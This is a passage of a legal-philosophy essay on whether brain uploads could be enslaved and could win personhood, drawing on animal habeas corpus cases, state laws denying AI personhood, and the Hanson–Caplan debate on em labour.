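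An independent archive could also keep the original scan. Investigators could run it on their own computers, show the resulting upload the company's records and ask whether they matched what the handler had agreed to. Its answer would be better evidence than that of a copy the company had been running for years. But the investigators would have created this new upload as a witness without its consent, and the inquiry would have to decide what to do with it afterward.

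## Present-day rulings and statutes on claimants who are not human

Lawyers have asked American courts to extend the ban on slavery, and habeas corpus, the writ that freed James Somerset, to whales, chimpanzees and elephants. They have lost every case so far. Several state legislatures have denied legal personhood to artificial intelligence before any court has had to consider granting it.

### Five orcas

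In October 2011, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and five individuals sued SeaWorld in a federal court in California as next friends of Tilikum, Katina, Corky, Kasatka and Ulises, wild-caught orcas that SeaWorld kept in San Diego and Orlando. They alleged that the company had subjected the orcas to slavery and involuntary servitude by tearing them from their families, confining them in concrete tanks, making them perform tricks and breeding them by artificial insemination. Kerr, Bernstein and colleagues, the orcas' lawyers, later defended the suit by arguing that the Thirteenth Amendment outlaws certain practices whatever the victim's race, creed, sex or species.

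In February 2012, Judge Jeffrey Miller dismissed *Tilikum v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc.*, holding that the Thirteenth Amendment protects only persons, by which he meant human beings. The amendment does not contain the word "person", so he inferred this limit from other evidence. An 1864 Webster's dictionary defined slavery as the subjection "of one person to the will of another", and the Emancipation Proclamation had freed "persons held as slaves". He also quoted the sentence in the Slaughter-House Cases that limits the word "involuntary" to human beings. Finally, he reasoned that the amendment must be about persons because it makes an exception for criminal punishment, and only persons can legally commit crimes.

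The next friends argued that courts read other parts of the Constitution more broadly as society changes, and cited cases on school segregation, contraception and sex discrimination. The judge replied that phrases such as "due process" and "equal protection" are open to broader readings, but that the Thirteenth Amendment "targets a single issue".

The judge formally dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, because plaintiffs whom the amendment does not protect have no injury that a court can remedy under it. But he had to interpret the amendment to reach that conclusion, and he dismissed the case "with prejudice", which normally stops the losing side from bringing the same claim again. Plaintiffs who lose on jurisdiction can usually still seek a hearing on the merits elsewhere, but the orcas had in effect lost on the merits too.

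### The same reasoning applied to a human brain

An upload's lawyer could accept the 1864 dictionary definition and argue that the insurance company subjects one person to another's will, but the definition leaves open what a person is. The Proclamation helps the upload slightly. Lincoln used "persons" for people whom state law treated as property, so being owned does not rule out the upload's being a person, though the people Lincoln had in mind were all human.

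The argument from criminal punishment is the weakest part of the ruling. Courts convict corporations, which nobody thinks can be slaves, and they never convict newborns, whom the amendment plainly protects. The punishment exception limits what the amendment forbids, so it is poor evidence of whom the amendment protects. Even on the judge's reasoning, an upload would have a stronger claim than an orca, since it could understand a charge, instruct a lawyer and regret the offense. Its claim would fail only because no criminal code yet provides for trying an upload.

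His point about the amendment's fixed meaning is harder to answer. A judge who thinks only human beings can be enslaved will not extend the ban to a new kind of being just because attitudes have changed. The upload's lawyer would have to argue that no extension is necessary, because "slavery" means what it meant in 1865 and this is a new case of it. The ruling in *Tilikum* leaves room for that argument, since it quotes the Slaughter-House Cases several times but never discusses the passage about slavery "now or hereafter".

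The judge used "humans" and "persons" interchangeably throughout the ruling. The distinction did not matter for an orca, but it could be decisive for an upload, which might be a person without being a human organism. A later court could treat his wording as settling that question, although nobody had raised it. One trial judge's decision does not bind any other judge, but higher courts have cited this one.

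### Elephants and habeas corpus

The Nonhuman Rights Project, a nonprofit that seeks legal rights for intelligent animals, has mostly relied on habeas corpus. Its best-known client is Happy, an Asian elephant that had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when her case reached New York's highest court. The project asked the courts to recognize her as a legal person and move her to a sanctuary. It submitted largely undisputed affidavits about elephants' self-awareness, memory and empathy, and it accepted that the zoo was obeying every law on elephant care.

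Happy the elephant lost her habeas corpus case by five votes to two in June 2022 (Dhanis and Nerozzi, 2022). Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* (2022) that an animal's intelligence is irrelevant, since the writ protects humans' liberty "because they are humans". She expected a flood of petitions against farmers, pet owners and researchers if Happy won. She also thought the Nonhuman Rights Project had undermined its case by asking for a different enclosure instead of freedom.

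Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) called the limit to human beings "mere assertion". That seems fair. DiFiore gave good reasons for caution about animals but did not explain why species should matter more than the abilities she agreed elephants have.

In January 2025, all six participating justices of the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against five elderly African elephants in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*. Colorado's habeas statute covers "any person", and the justices took this to mean a human being. They relied partly on the state's general definition of "person", which is odd, because that definition also includes corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity". The elephants lost even though the trial judge had accepted, for the purpose of the motion, that they would be better off in a sanctuary.

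A Michigan appeals court rejected another of the project's petitions later in 2025. In January 2026, the Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals rejected one on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. Its *Summary Disposition Order* (2026) cites a 1980 case in which a defendant charged with theft argued that he had acted to prevent a greater evil. The court in that case held that a dolphin was not "any other person" he could claim to have protected.

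Hawaii's Supreme Court then agreed to review the case, in its *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), and heard arguments in November. It had not yet ruled, according to Ladao (2026) in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. Eugene Fahey, a former judge of New York's highest court, supports the elephants in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). In 2018 he joined his colleagues in refusing to hear an appeal for two chimpanzees, but wrote separately that the chimpanzees' detention raised a deep ethical dilemma.

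An upload would avoid some of the elephants' difficulties. The Colorado trial judge found that the project had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. An upload could tell the court whom it wanted as its next friend, if the company let it communicate.

The objection about moving from one enclosure to another is more troublesome, because a freed upload needs a server just as a freed elephant needs a sanctuary. The project conceded that the elephants should not be released in Colorado Springs. But an upload on a server it rented could decide what to do next, including whether to move again, so its lawyer should ask for that arrangement. If the lawyer instead asked the court to hand the upload to a charity that would control it, however kindly, a judge could raise the same objection that DiFiore raised about Happy.

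### Somerset in the New York case

The Nonhuman Rights Project cited Somerset v. Stewart in a reply brief for Happy, an elephant, and Judge Rowan Wilson made the case central to his dissent. He argued that a captive's lack of legal personhood could not justify refusing habeas corpus, because courts had used the writ to free people whom the law treated as chattel, and wives and children whom the law placed under the control of husbands and fathers.

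Wilson's main American example was Lemmon v. People. Juliet Lemmon had stopped in New York with eight slaves on her way from Virginia to Texas. Louis Napoleon, a free Black abolitionist, applied for habeas corpus on their behalf, and Judge Elijah Paine freed them. In 1860, three years after Dred Scott, New York's highest court upheld his decision. Wilson pointed out that DiFiore had recently praised Paine as "heroic".

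DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". Her criticism was a little unfair to Wilson, who had written that "human beings should have greater rights than elephants". He used the slavery cases to show what the writ could do, and that argument did not depend on Happy resembling a slave.

But those cases don't support Wilson's conclusion that the writ can free a captive even if positive law makes the confinement lawful. No positive law had authorized Somerset's captor to hold him. In Lemmon, a New York statute already freed slaves whose owners brought them into the state, and Paine relied on it as well as on natural law. Happy's captors were in a much stronger legal position than Somerset's because federal and state laws regulate zoos and allow them to keep elephants. The Colorado trial judge likewise said that the zoo there acted under "a broad framework of laws".

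An upload would be better off than Happy in this respect, since no statute yet licenses anyone to hold one. A well-meaning legislature could take that advantage away by requiring companies to register their uploads, limiting the uploads' working hours and sending inspectors. A company that followed these rules could cite them as permission to keep its uploads, much as the zoos cited animal welfare law. Such a statute should state that nothing in it authorizes holding an upload against its will.

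Modern judges also treat legal silence differently from Lord Mansfield, who counted it against the captor. The Colorado justices refused to help the elephants because the law did not expressly allow animals to use the writ, and wrote that a legislature that wanted this "would have explicitly said so". Legal silence would likewise favor the company holding an upload until a court accepted the upload as a person.

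### The capacity for duties

Several of these courts have reasoned that rights depend on the ability to bear duties. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, quotes a New York appeals court that ruled against two chimpanzees because their mental abilities did not enable them to bear legal duties or answer for their actions. A Connecticut court ruled in 2019 that the elephants Beulah, Minnie and Karen could not take on the responsibilities of the "social compact" behind the state's constitution. Connecticut's judges had used the same idea against slaves in 1837, in Nancy Jackson's case. That history is a reason to be wary of the idea, though it does not show that the idea is wrong about elephants.

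The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Petition for Certification* (2020) challenged the test in Connecticut, and Wilson attacked it in New York. He pointed out that small children and profoundly disabled adults have rights without being able to bear duties. He argued that a right requires somebody else to have a duty. Federal law forbids people to kill bald eagles and requires nothing of the eagles in return. DiFiore answered that human beings as a species can accept responsibilities, while animals can do so neither "individually nor collectively". That explains why infants keep their rights, but it also makes the test largely about species again.

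The insurance company's upload would pass the test as an individual. It follows instructions, meets deadlines and knows what fraud is, because the claims handler it was copied from did. Nobody can yet hold it legally accountable, but only because no law provides for that. A court that refused it rights for this reason would be treating a gap in the law as proof that the upload could not bear duties.

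Punishing an upload would still be difficult. An upload who owns nothing could not pay a fine, and a prison sentence would mean little to one whom the company can already pause. If one of a hundred copies committed fraud, a court would have to decide whether the other 99, who might all remember planning it, shared the guilt. Scanning might also leave some uploads too damaged to understand a rule. DiFiore's approach would protect these damaged uploads if courts counted uploads as part of the human species, or as a group whose members can usually bear duties.

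The larger problem is that passing the test might not sway a judge much, because an AI agent with no feelings could also follow rules and carry insurance. Ehrett observes that today's language models seem to have many of the traits that lawyers claimed for the chimpanzees. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" so that they could pay for the damage they caused. The proposal drew a backlash, and the Parliament has not repeated it in later resolutions. A judge who did not want to admit every reliable program would need another requirement, and the most obvious one is being human.

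### Sending the claimant to the legislature

Judges in New York, Colorado and Hawaii all told the project to take its case to lawmakers. Two of the Hawaii judges wrote separately to stress this, and noted that the legislature had already passed laws against animal cruelty. In New York, DiFiore listed the state's laws on cruelty, ivory, trusts for pets and the use of elephants in entertainment.

No comparable laws protect uploads. The cruelty laws of Hawaii and New York define an animal as every living creature except a human being. A nonhuman upload would still have to be a living creature to qualify, and a program on a server probably isn't one. An upload could therefore lose in court for much the same reason as an elephant and have less protection afterward.

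DiFiore's concern about disruption would have less force in an early case about uploads, because no industry depends on them yet, while farming and medical research depend on animals. Once banks and insurers ran millions of uploads, a judge could reuse her argument with few changes.

An upload's lawyer might prefer to file in New York, even though Happy lost there. DiFiore accepted that New York's courts decide how far the common-law writ reaches, so a later court could extend it. Judges in Colorado and Hawaii held that a statute defines who can use the writ, so only those states' legislatures can change that.

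But one sentence in DiFiore's opinion would be a serious obstacle there. She wrote that using habeas corpus to extend legal personhood "beyond living humans" was not a matter for the courts, and cited a 1972 case about fetuses. The handler died before the company scanned her brain, so her upload is a clear example of a claimant outside that phrase. The Nonhuman Rights Project had cited the same case for nearly the opposite point, that being a legal person and being human are different things.

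A federal court would find it harder to defer to Congress if an upload relied on the Thirteenth Amendment, which takes effect without further legislation. But the court could still reject the claim by reading the amendment narrowly, as a federal district court did in Tilikum v. Sea World (2012), when it dismissed a suit on behalf of five orcas because the amendment applies only to humans.

### State laws on artificial intelligence

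Some legislatures have already denied personhood to AI. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, describes Idaho's 2022 law as the first in the country to do so. The statute also denies personhood to environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Corporations and cities keep their status because the law exempts any "legal entity recognized by the laws of the state of Idaho" before July 1, 2022.

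In 2023 North Dakota changed its code's general definition of "person" to exclude AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law bars the state from granting personhood to AI and other nonhuman things, including land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. It preserves corporate personhood by defining legal personhood to include entities "other than an individual".

Bills elsewhere would go further. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Ehrett quotes, would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and bar anyone from considering them to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". A Missouri bill introduced in 2025 would likewise declare AI non-sentient. California's law is narrower. According to Kalantry, it stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but leaves open what AI is.

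Utah's law may also be in dispute, but the evidence is thin. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an online essay, mentions an "ongoing legal battle in Utah" over the law without naming a case, a court or anyone involved. Kalantry wrote in 2025 that no court had yet granted personhood to AI.

One sponsor, Tammy Nichols, then an Idaho representative, told colleagues that she did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences". She later told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, and that giving machines standing in court would cause confusion. Another sponsor, Representative Brooks of Utah, said that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". He told Kalantry that AI might eventually show humanlike features but that this would not make it a person.

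Kalantry concludes that these legislators use genetics as the test of personhood. Both states also protect embryos as human beings because they belong to the human species. She objects that both states kept corporations as legal persons, although corporations have no genes either. The objection is strong against anyone who says that only humans can be legal persons, but weaker against a legislator who shares DiFiore's view that corporations are merely a convenient way for humans to act together.

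The genetic test seems stranger when applied to uploads than to corporations. Idaho and Utah would protect an embryo, which has a human genome but no memories, yet the test excludes an upload with a human being's memories because it has no genome. Many people would find it hard to explain to an upload that remembers growing up why genes should settle the matter.

Kalantry and Ehrett nevertheless both oppose personhood for present-day AI, partly because developers could use it to avoid liability. They fear that if a chatbot were a legal person, its victims might have to sue the chatbot, which has no money. This argument is weaker for an upload that works for an insurer, because human claims handlers are legal persons and their employers usually still have to pay for their mistakes at work. A legislature could apply the same rule to uploads.

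### Is an upload "artificial intelligence"?

The Idaho, Utah and North Dakota legislators wrote these laws with computer programs, animals and rivers in mind, so the wording fits uploads awkwardly. If a statute does not define artificial intelligence, a judge would probably look for the ordinary meaning, as the Hawaii and Colorado courts did with "person". The company would argue that an upload is plainly intelligent, and plainly artificial because engineers made it and it runs on a computer. The upload's lawyer would reply that people use the term for systems that engineers design or train to do what minds do, and that the company only copied the handler's mind, which nobody designed.

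The reply is reasonable, but I doubt that most judges would accept it from a voice coming out of a server. (A statute passed after uploads existed might draw the distinction clearly.)

Even if the upload succeeded in Idaho, the company could invoke the state's ban on personhood for inanimate objects, since the hardware is certainly one. The upload could answer that the claimant is the mind, not the machine, just as a human claimant is more than a collection of molecules. The exception for existing legal entities would not help the upload much, because it is about bodies such as cities and corporations. The upload might say that Idaho recognized the handler as a person before July 2022, but that argument would work only if the upload and the handler were the same person.

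North Dakota's wording would do more damage because it changed the state's general definition of "person". An upload that counted as AI would lose the protection of laws throughout the code that use that word. To keep it, the upload would have to show that it was an individual, and a court could easily read "individual" to mean a living human being.

The phrase "other than an individual" in Utah's law gives the upload a possible argument. The upload could argue that the law covers only the artificial personhood that corporations have, whereas it claims to be an individual. The company would reply that the legislature listed AI so that nobody could call it an individual, which is probably the more natural reading.

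Ohio's bill would leave an upload the least room to claim protection. It covers software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions such as learning, and an upload does that even if one calls it emulation. Under the clause on consciousness, a court would then have to treat the upload as unconscious despite the best evidence to the contrary, such as a neuroscientist's testimony that it reproduces every relevant process in the handler's brain. A legislature can decide the legal consequences of being conscious, but passing a law does not change whether the upload is conscious.

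Both sides would be tempted to interpret the Thirteenth Amendment one way and these statutes another. The company would argue that the amendment covers only human beings because its drafters had nobody else in mind, but that the words "artificial intelligence" are broad enough to cover uploads. The upload would argue that the word "slavery" is broad enough to cover its situation, but that the Idaho legislators never thought of uploads. A judge who applied one method to both texts would give each side one victory. The upload should prefer the method based on the breadth of the words, which would win it the amendment, because a state statute cannot override the Constitution.

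### Deciding before anyone can object

Like Dred Scott, these laws exclude a whole class from legal personhood, regardless of what an individual member could show. But Taney denied citizenship to people who already had it. The Idaho law took nothing from anyone who existed, and the legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote.

Deciding early can even have an advantage. Legislators in 2022 owned no shares in companies that ran uploads, and none of their constituents' jobs or savings depended on uploads. If they had considered the question carefully, they might have been more impartial than any later legislature will be.

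Legislators did not consider uploads when they passed these statutes, and no upload was there to object. The first upload in Idaho would find the law already against it, and its supporters would have to persuade a majority to repeal that law on behalf of someone who cannot vote. A future court might also use these statutes as Taney used the colonial laws against Black people, as evidence that the public had never regarded such beings as persons. A legislature could reduce both dangers by limiting its law to systems that do not reproduce a particular human brain, or by giving it an expiry date.

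### What the animal cases can show about uploads

No court has ruled on an upload, and the judges who wrote about "humans" in these cases chose the word to exclude animals. We can only guess what they would have said about a copy of a human brain. The unbroken run of defeats is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rulings were not independent and the later courts relied heavily on the earlier ones. The Colorado justices cited the New York courts, and Hawaii's judges cited both.

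The cases are better evidence of how a court would handle an upload's first petition. SeaWorld, the Bronx Zoo, the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo and the city of Honolulu all won on motions to dismiss, before any trial. The judges often praised the animals' intelligence, but this did not change the outcome. An upload's lawyer might therefore spend years assembling proof of consciousness and never get to present it. It would be wiser to begin with the meaning of "person" and argue that the upload is a human being in the sense that matters, instead of a very clever nonhuman.

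Hawaii's Supreme Court could still change this by ruling for the elephants Mari and Vaigai, but its reasons would matter more to uploads than the result. A ruling that any autonomous being can use the writ of habeas corpus would help uploads directly. If the court relied on what captivity does to an elephant's body, or on Hawaii's particular history, uploads would gain little beyond an example of a court ruling for a nonhuman claimant.

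## Arguments for and against comparing uploads with enslaved people

There are no real uploads to study, so legal scholars and economists have used hypothetical cases. Their arguments are no basis for predicting how a court would rule, but they help separate objections that apply to uploads from those that apply only to other kinds of AI.

### An AI asks for its freedom

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the law professor Solum (1992) imagined a future in which AIs drive cars, manage factories and write best-selling romance novels. One of them claims that the Thirteenth Amendment forbids anyone to own it, and a lawyer sues its owner. Solum set aside reasons for freeing the AI based only on benefits to humans, such as that it might work better if no one owned it. He asked whether a court should free it for its own sake, and considered three objections.

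One objection to giving AIs rights was that an AI is not human. Some people think the idea of a person is inseparable from human life, because nobody has ever met another kind of person. Solum replied that the idea could change once people dealt with AIs every day. He had more trouble with someone who admits that an AI has every quality that matters but still refuses it rights because humans would lose by granting them. He compared this position to that of slave owners who said that slaves could have no rights because they were not white, or because whites would suffer. But he conceded that the comparison does not refute the view that morality covers only dealings between humans. He wrote that he did not know how to answer someone who says the deepest reason for protecting people is that they are human "like us".

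The claims handler's upload could answer the objection that it isn't "like us" better than Solum's AI could. The upload qualifies if being "like us" means having had a childhood, a sense of humor and a fear of death. An objector who excludes it for lacking flesh has to explain why flesh matters so much.

A second objection was that an AI would lack something essential. Solum considered six candidates: a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity of thoughts and words to be about something), feelings, interests and free will. He rejected the soul as a basis for law because courts in a society of many faiths should give reasons that all citizens can accept. He expected jurors to judge consciousness from experience. If the AIs they met outside the courtroom behaved as only conscious beings do, jurors would be inclined to believe an AI that testified to being conscious.

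A skeptic could answer that a simulated mind may not think, just as a simulated earthquake does not shake the ground. Solum replied that an AI can do a real person's job, such as managing a trust, while nobody can ride a simulated wave on a real surfboard. Still, he admitted that behavior can mislead, because scientists who learned how brains produce consciousness might discover that a convincing AI produced only its outward signs. But if the AI's behavior and inner workings both pointed to consciousness, there would be very good reason to believe it was conscious.

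This argument is stronger for uploads than for other AI systems. A language model learns to talk about feelings from what humans have written, so it might say that it suffers whether or not it does. An upload's talk of suffering would come from the same causes as the handler's. But Solum acknowledged that emotions may depend on hormones and other brain chemistry that a computer lacks. A crude emulation could also omit whatever feelings depend on. The handler certainly had feelings, so the only doubt about an upload is whether the copying left something out.

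The last objection was that makers own what they make. John Locke argued that people own their labor and therefore what they produce with it. By that reasoning, developers own AIs, but parents also own their children. As Solum recounts, Sir Robert Filmer defended the divine right of kings by arguing that Adam had absolute dominion over his children because he fathered them. Locke replied that God gives children life. He added that someone who could build a living creature and put a soul in it might have some claim to destroy it, which makes it harder to cite him in defense of AIs.

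Solum gave an answer that does not depend on God. If scientists synthesized DNA from raw materials and built an exact duplicate of a human being, the duplicate would surely not be a natural slave. Whether anyone may own a mind therefore depends on whether it is a person, not on who built it.

An upload closely resembles that duplicate. Even on Locke's premises, the insurance company has a weaker claim than an AI developer, because the company made a scanner and a file but not the mind. Most of the mind came from the handler's parents, her teachers and her own efforts, so the company would have to say that it bought the mind from her.

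### Terms of service and prosthetic brains

João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discussed Amazon's comedy series *Upload* in their JURIST essay *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021). The hero, Nathan, is dying when he accepts the terms of service of Horizen, the company that will run his mind. Once uploaded, he cannot own property or make contracts. His girlfriend pays for the account and decides what he wears and eats, and Horizen owns whatever the uploads create.

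Marinotti and Lubin argue that ordinary copyright and contract law could produce this kind of servitude without anyone intending it. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen, China, found that articles written by a program called Dreamwriter deserved copyright, but gave the rights to Tencent, which had created the program. They also say that California courts enforce even take-it-or-leave-it contracts, such as terms of service, unless the results are overly harsh or one-sided. A court that did not regard uploads as persons would not consider a contract overly harsh because it harmed them.

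This reasoning leaves out Nathan, who was alive and human when he agreed. A court could ask how harsh the terms were on him then. But once a customer has died, the heirs are best placed to complain, and they may have been paid.

Colonial slavery developed through practice, without a statute that expressly authorized it. An opponent of upload servitude might likewise find no such statute to repeal, only standard contracts, and copyright rules that legislators wrote for other purposes.

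Marinotti and Lubin also criticize the activists in the series, who demand that everyone be able to afford uploading but do not ask what rights uploads would have. They conclude that lawyers should not automatically invoke human rights law when a new technology appears. This is sensible for a right to be uploaded, because without further protection that right would put many more people in Nathan's position, but it is less convincing for a right not to be owned.

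Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, compared three legal positions for an upload. If the upload were property, its owner could freeze, rewind or erase it. If it were a protected nonperson, it would be more like livestock. The law would forbid harmful alterations and regulate its disposal, but it would have no freedom. Muzyka compared this status to the Roman idea of a slave as a "talking instrument". He thought lawyers might well choose it because they expect a human to have a body and human parents. In the third position, the upload would be a human person.

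Muzyka argued for full personhood by analogy with prosthetics. The law treats a person with an artificial arm, or with an implant replacing part of the brain, as the same human being, so it should treat someone whose whole brain is artificial the same way. The argument applies better to a patient whose brain is replaced piece by piece than to the handler, whose brain had died before the company built a copy. It does suggest that no particular organ has to be biological for someone to be a person.

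Muzyka suggested that if the original is still alive, the upload could be paused until the original died, or it could spend three to five years as the original's ward. He saw a flaw in wardship because the upload of a five-year-old could become a legal adult when the child was only ten. He also suggested immediately treating the upload as the original's adult descendant, with the same surname but none of the original's property. This is the best of his proposals because it would free the upload without anyone having to decide whether it was the same person as the original. A claim to keep the original's citizenship would require that decision.

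### Would most uploads be slaves?

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes an economy in which uploads do most of the work. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objected that most of these workers would in effect be slaves. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had been careful not to claim otherwise.

That July, Caplan argued that most people would not see uploads as human, so neither would their legal systems. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barriers, they would choose whatever was most profitable. He added that employers usually treat workers better than slaves partly because they cannot tell what a worker is capable of. With uploads, they could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, then threatening to torture any other copy that did not match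 their results. Owners would also choose docile people to copy, so revolt would be unlikely.

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that people would treat uploads worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which sympathy vanishes once someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. Fiction is weak evidence, and some stories make audiences pity a robot. The families of uploads would also have known the originals for decades.

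Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This is a good point about the first volunteers, whom he imagines as high earners at the peak of their careers. It does not apply to people like the claims handler, who sold a scan to take effect at her death, or to copies that owners make after attitudes have changed.

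Hanson also read up on the economics of slavery and summarized it in *The Future of Slavery*, another post on Overcoming Bias. He distinguished four ways of controlling workers:

- Under full control, owners direct everything and use pain, as they did in galleys, silver mines and cotton fields.
- Under mixed control, slaves keep some discretion and some of their earnings, which was more common for household servants and in complex jobs.
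- Under debt, workers owe a loan but mostly choose their own jobs and homes.
- Under ransom, owners sell slaves their freedom, or sell it to their families.

Full control works best for simple jobs. Complex jobs depend on motivation, and a resentful worker can do a lot of damage. Hanson expected most uploads to have complex jobs, so he thought full control would be rare and debt would usually serve employers well enough. He found no data on whether slave buyers in the American South valued docility. Buyers did pay more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which somewhat favors Caplan.

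*Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) corrects two of Hanson's historical mistakes, both of which made slavery look more marginal than it was. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South, but they were at least 25 percent in Tennessee and as much as 57 percent in South Carolina. He had also suggested that credit market failures might explain why owners did not convert slaves into debtors, and had listed better credit among the trends that discourage slavery. But the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves.

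Hanson also considers debt mild because the debtor can choose where to work. The peons of New Mexico could not, and an upload whose creditor owned the server could not either.

Both economists also drew on experience with workers who remember the previous day, which an upload might not. Suppose the insurance company saves the handler's upload on its best morning, when it is rested and keen, and restarts it from that moment every day. The company would not need to torture the upload or look for a docile one, and the difficulty of motivating slaves in complex jobs would largely disappear. Hanson conceded that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive upload could fill a whole sector of the economy.

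Peter McCluskey wrote in a comment on Caplan's post that uploads might run so fast that an owner who checked on them once a day would see them only once every three or four years of their time. That would make it hard to supervise long projects closely, but it would matter little for an uploaded claims handler whom the company resets every night.

Caplan is more convincing about what owners could do, and Hanson about the first volunteers. They also differ over whether anyone would suffer. Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious. If they aren't, he says, his scenario would be a great outcome, with humans rich and safe. If they are, and he is right about the rest, it would be slavery on an enormous scale.

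### Everyone knew they were human

Perhaps the most serious objection to the comparison is that James Somerset, Dred Scott, the peons and the indentured workers were human beings, and the people who denied them protection knew it, whereas someone can honestly doubt that an upload is a person.

Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, offers a partial reply in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, noting that American law has denied rights to people whom everyone recognized as human. New York, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island did not let married women own and control property until 1848. North Carolina's supreme court held that a husband could not be convicted of beating his wife unless he injured her permanently or acted with great cruelty. Corporations, which cannot think or feel, already had some of the rights that these women lacked.

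In a companion essay, *Of Another Mind*, Forrest concludes that people set aside ethical questions about personhood when facing them would conflict with their financial, personal or cultural interests. She predicts that the owners of a self-aware AI would have reasons to keep quiet about it.

Forrest's examples show that being human was not enough to secure rights, but not that a new claimant deserves them. Owners would be likely to resist whether or not the claim was sound. Companies would also fight an order to free their payroll software, because it would cost them money, and in that case they would be right. Forrest's history is better used as a reason to distrust witnesses with a stake in the outcome, such as an expert whom the insurance company pays to testify that uploads feel nothing.

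Forrest also thinks that if nobody can tell whether an AI is sentient, the AI should get the benefit of the doubt. Applying this rule to every chatbot could be very expensive. The rule is easier to accept for uploads, because there would be fewer reasons to doubt that they are sentient.

The seal of the British campaign against the slave trade showed a kneeling man with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" The appeal relied on its audience already knowing that he was human. An upload making the same appeal could not count on strangers to agree, although a brother of the person who was uploaded might.

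### Corporations and the human community

Solum gave a good reason to be wary of using corporations as a precedent, although they seem to offer a simpler one because they became legal persons without having to show that they had minds. A corporation may be only a placeholder for the rights of human beings, because taking its property injures the shareholders. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it protected corporate political spending in Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (2010), saying that the law in question penalized associations of citizens. Uploads have no shareholders whose rights could justify protecting them.

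Corporate personhood would also be an odd thing for an upload to ask for, because shareholders own corporations. A legislature could make uploads legal persons so that customers could sue them for mistakes, and still leave them the company's property.

Ehrett opposes personhood for AI mainly because he thinks it would harm humans. He fears that it would make developers harder to hold liable and also increase their political power. An AI depends on its hardware, so the company that owns the hardware would end up speaking for the AI. He also expects that treating AI companions as persons would remove the stigma from relationships with them and leave people lonelier. And he argues that if AIs earned personhood by their cognitive performance, people with intellectual disabilities would come to seem less valuable.

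The aquarium problem applies to uploads as much as to any other AI and is a strong argument for independent guardians and a choice of hosts. The argument about disability applies to uploads much less, because an upload can base its claim on the life it remembers, while even a brilliant AI has to rely on its abilities. A forgetful upload of a mediocre claims handler would have the same claim as the upload of a great physicist. The effect on loneliness could be good or bad. A widower who talks to his wife's upload every evening is keeping up an old relationship, though perhaps at the expense of new ones.

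Ehrett ends by endorsing the law professor Richard Cupp's view that humans are persons because they belong to a human community whose members can normally accept duties, not because of their individual intelligence. Ehrett means this to exclude AI, and it probably does exclude today's systems. But the claims handler belonged to that community all her life, and her upload would still have friends and relatives in it. Ehrett could answer that he was speaking of embodied human beings, but he would then need a separate argument for why the body matters.

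### Copying, pausing and deleting

Critics of the comparison may reasonably say that no history of human bondage covers what an owner can do to an upload. An enslaved person had one body and one life, but an owner can run a thousand copies of an upload, stop them all for a year and delete most of them.

Solum imagined a device with a red button marked "Obey" that could override an AI's will, and asked whether such an AI could have free will. He answered that if someone implanted a device like that in a human brain, the victim would lose an important capacity but would still be a person. The same can be said of a pause button. A company's ability to stop an upload shows how much power the company has, but has no bearing on whether the upload is a person.

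In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown described the common feature of slavery as one person possessing another and using them as if they had no will of their own. He said this was always a fiction, because enslaved people did have wills. An owner who could edit an upload might actually remove its will, so in this respect the comparison understates what could happen to uploads.

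Comparing uploads with enslaved people may overstate the harm in other respects. An upload feels nothing while paused, and a short pause might deprive it of little except time with the people it loves. Deleting one of two copies that separated a minute ago may be closer to causing a minute's amnesia than to killing someone. Whipping an enslaved person, by contrast, is clearly a serious harm. Lawmakers could learn from slavery who should not have this much power, but they would have to work out separately how bad each use of it is.

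A human past does not help an upload here and could make things worse. An AI that no one had trained to fear deletion might be indifferent to it, but the handler's upload would remember being afraid to die.

Copying would also remove an old limit on slavery. Hanson notes that slave populations usually shrank until another war replenished them, because raising children took too long to repay the investment. (The American South was an exception.)

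### Revolt, war and allies

Lawyers won Somerset his freedom, but Dred Scott lost his case, and it took a war to undo that ruling. In the Haitian revolution, which began in 1791, enslaved people overthrew one of the richest slave colonies that had ever existed. Brown told 80,000 Hours that it is remarkable there were any rebellions in the Americas, given how owners kept control. Owners might cut off an ear or an arm if someone disobeyed. Even so, people escaped and founded free communities in the backcountry.

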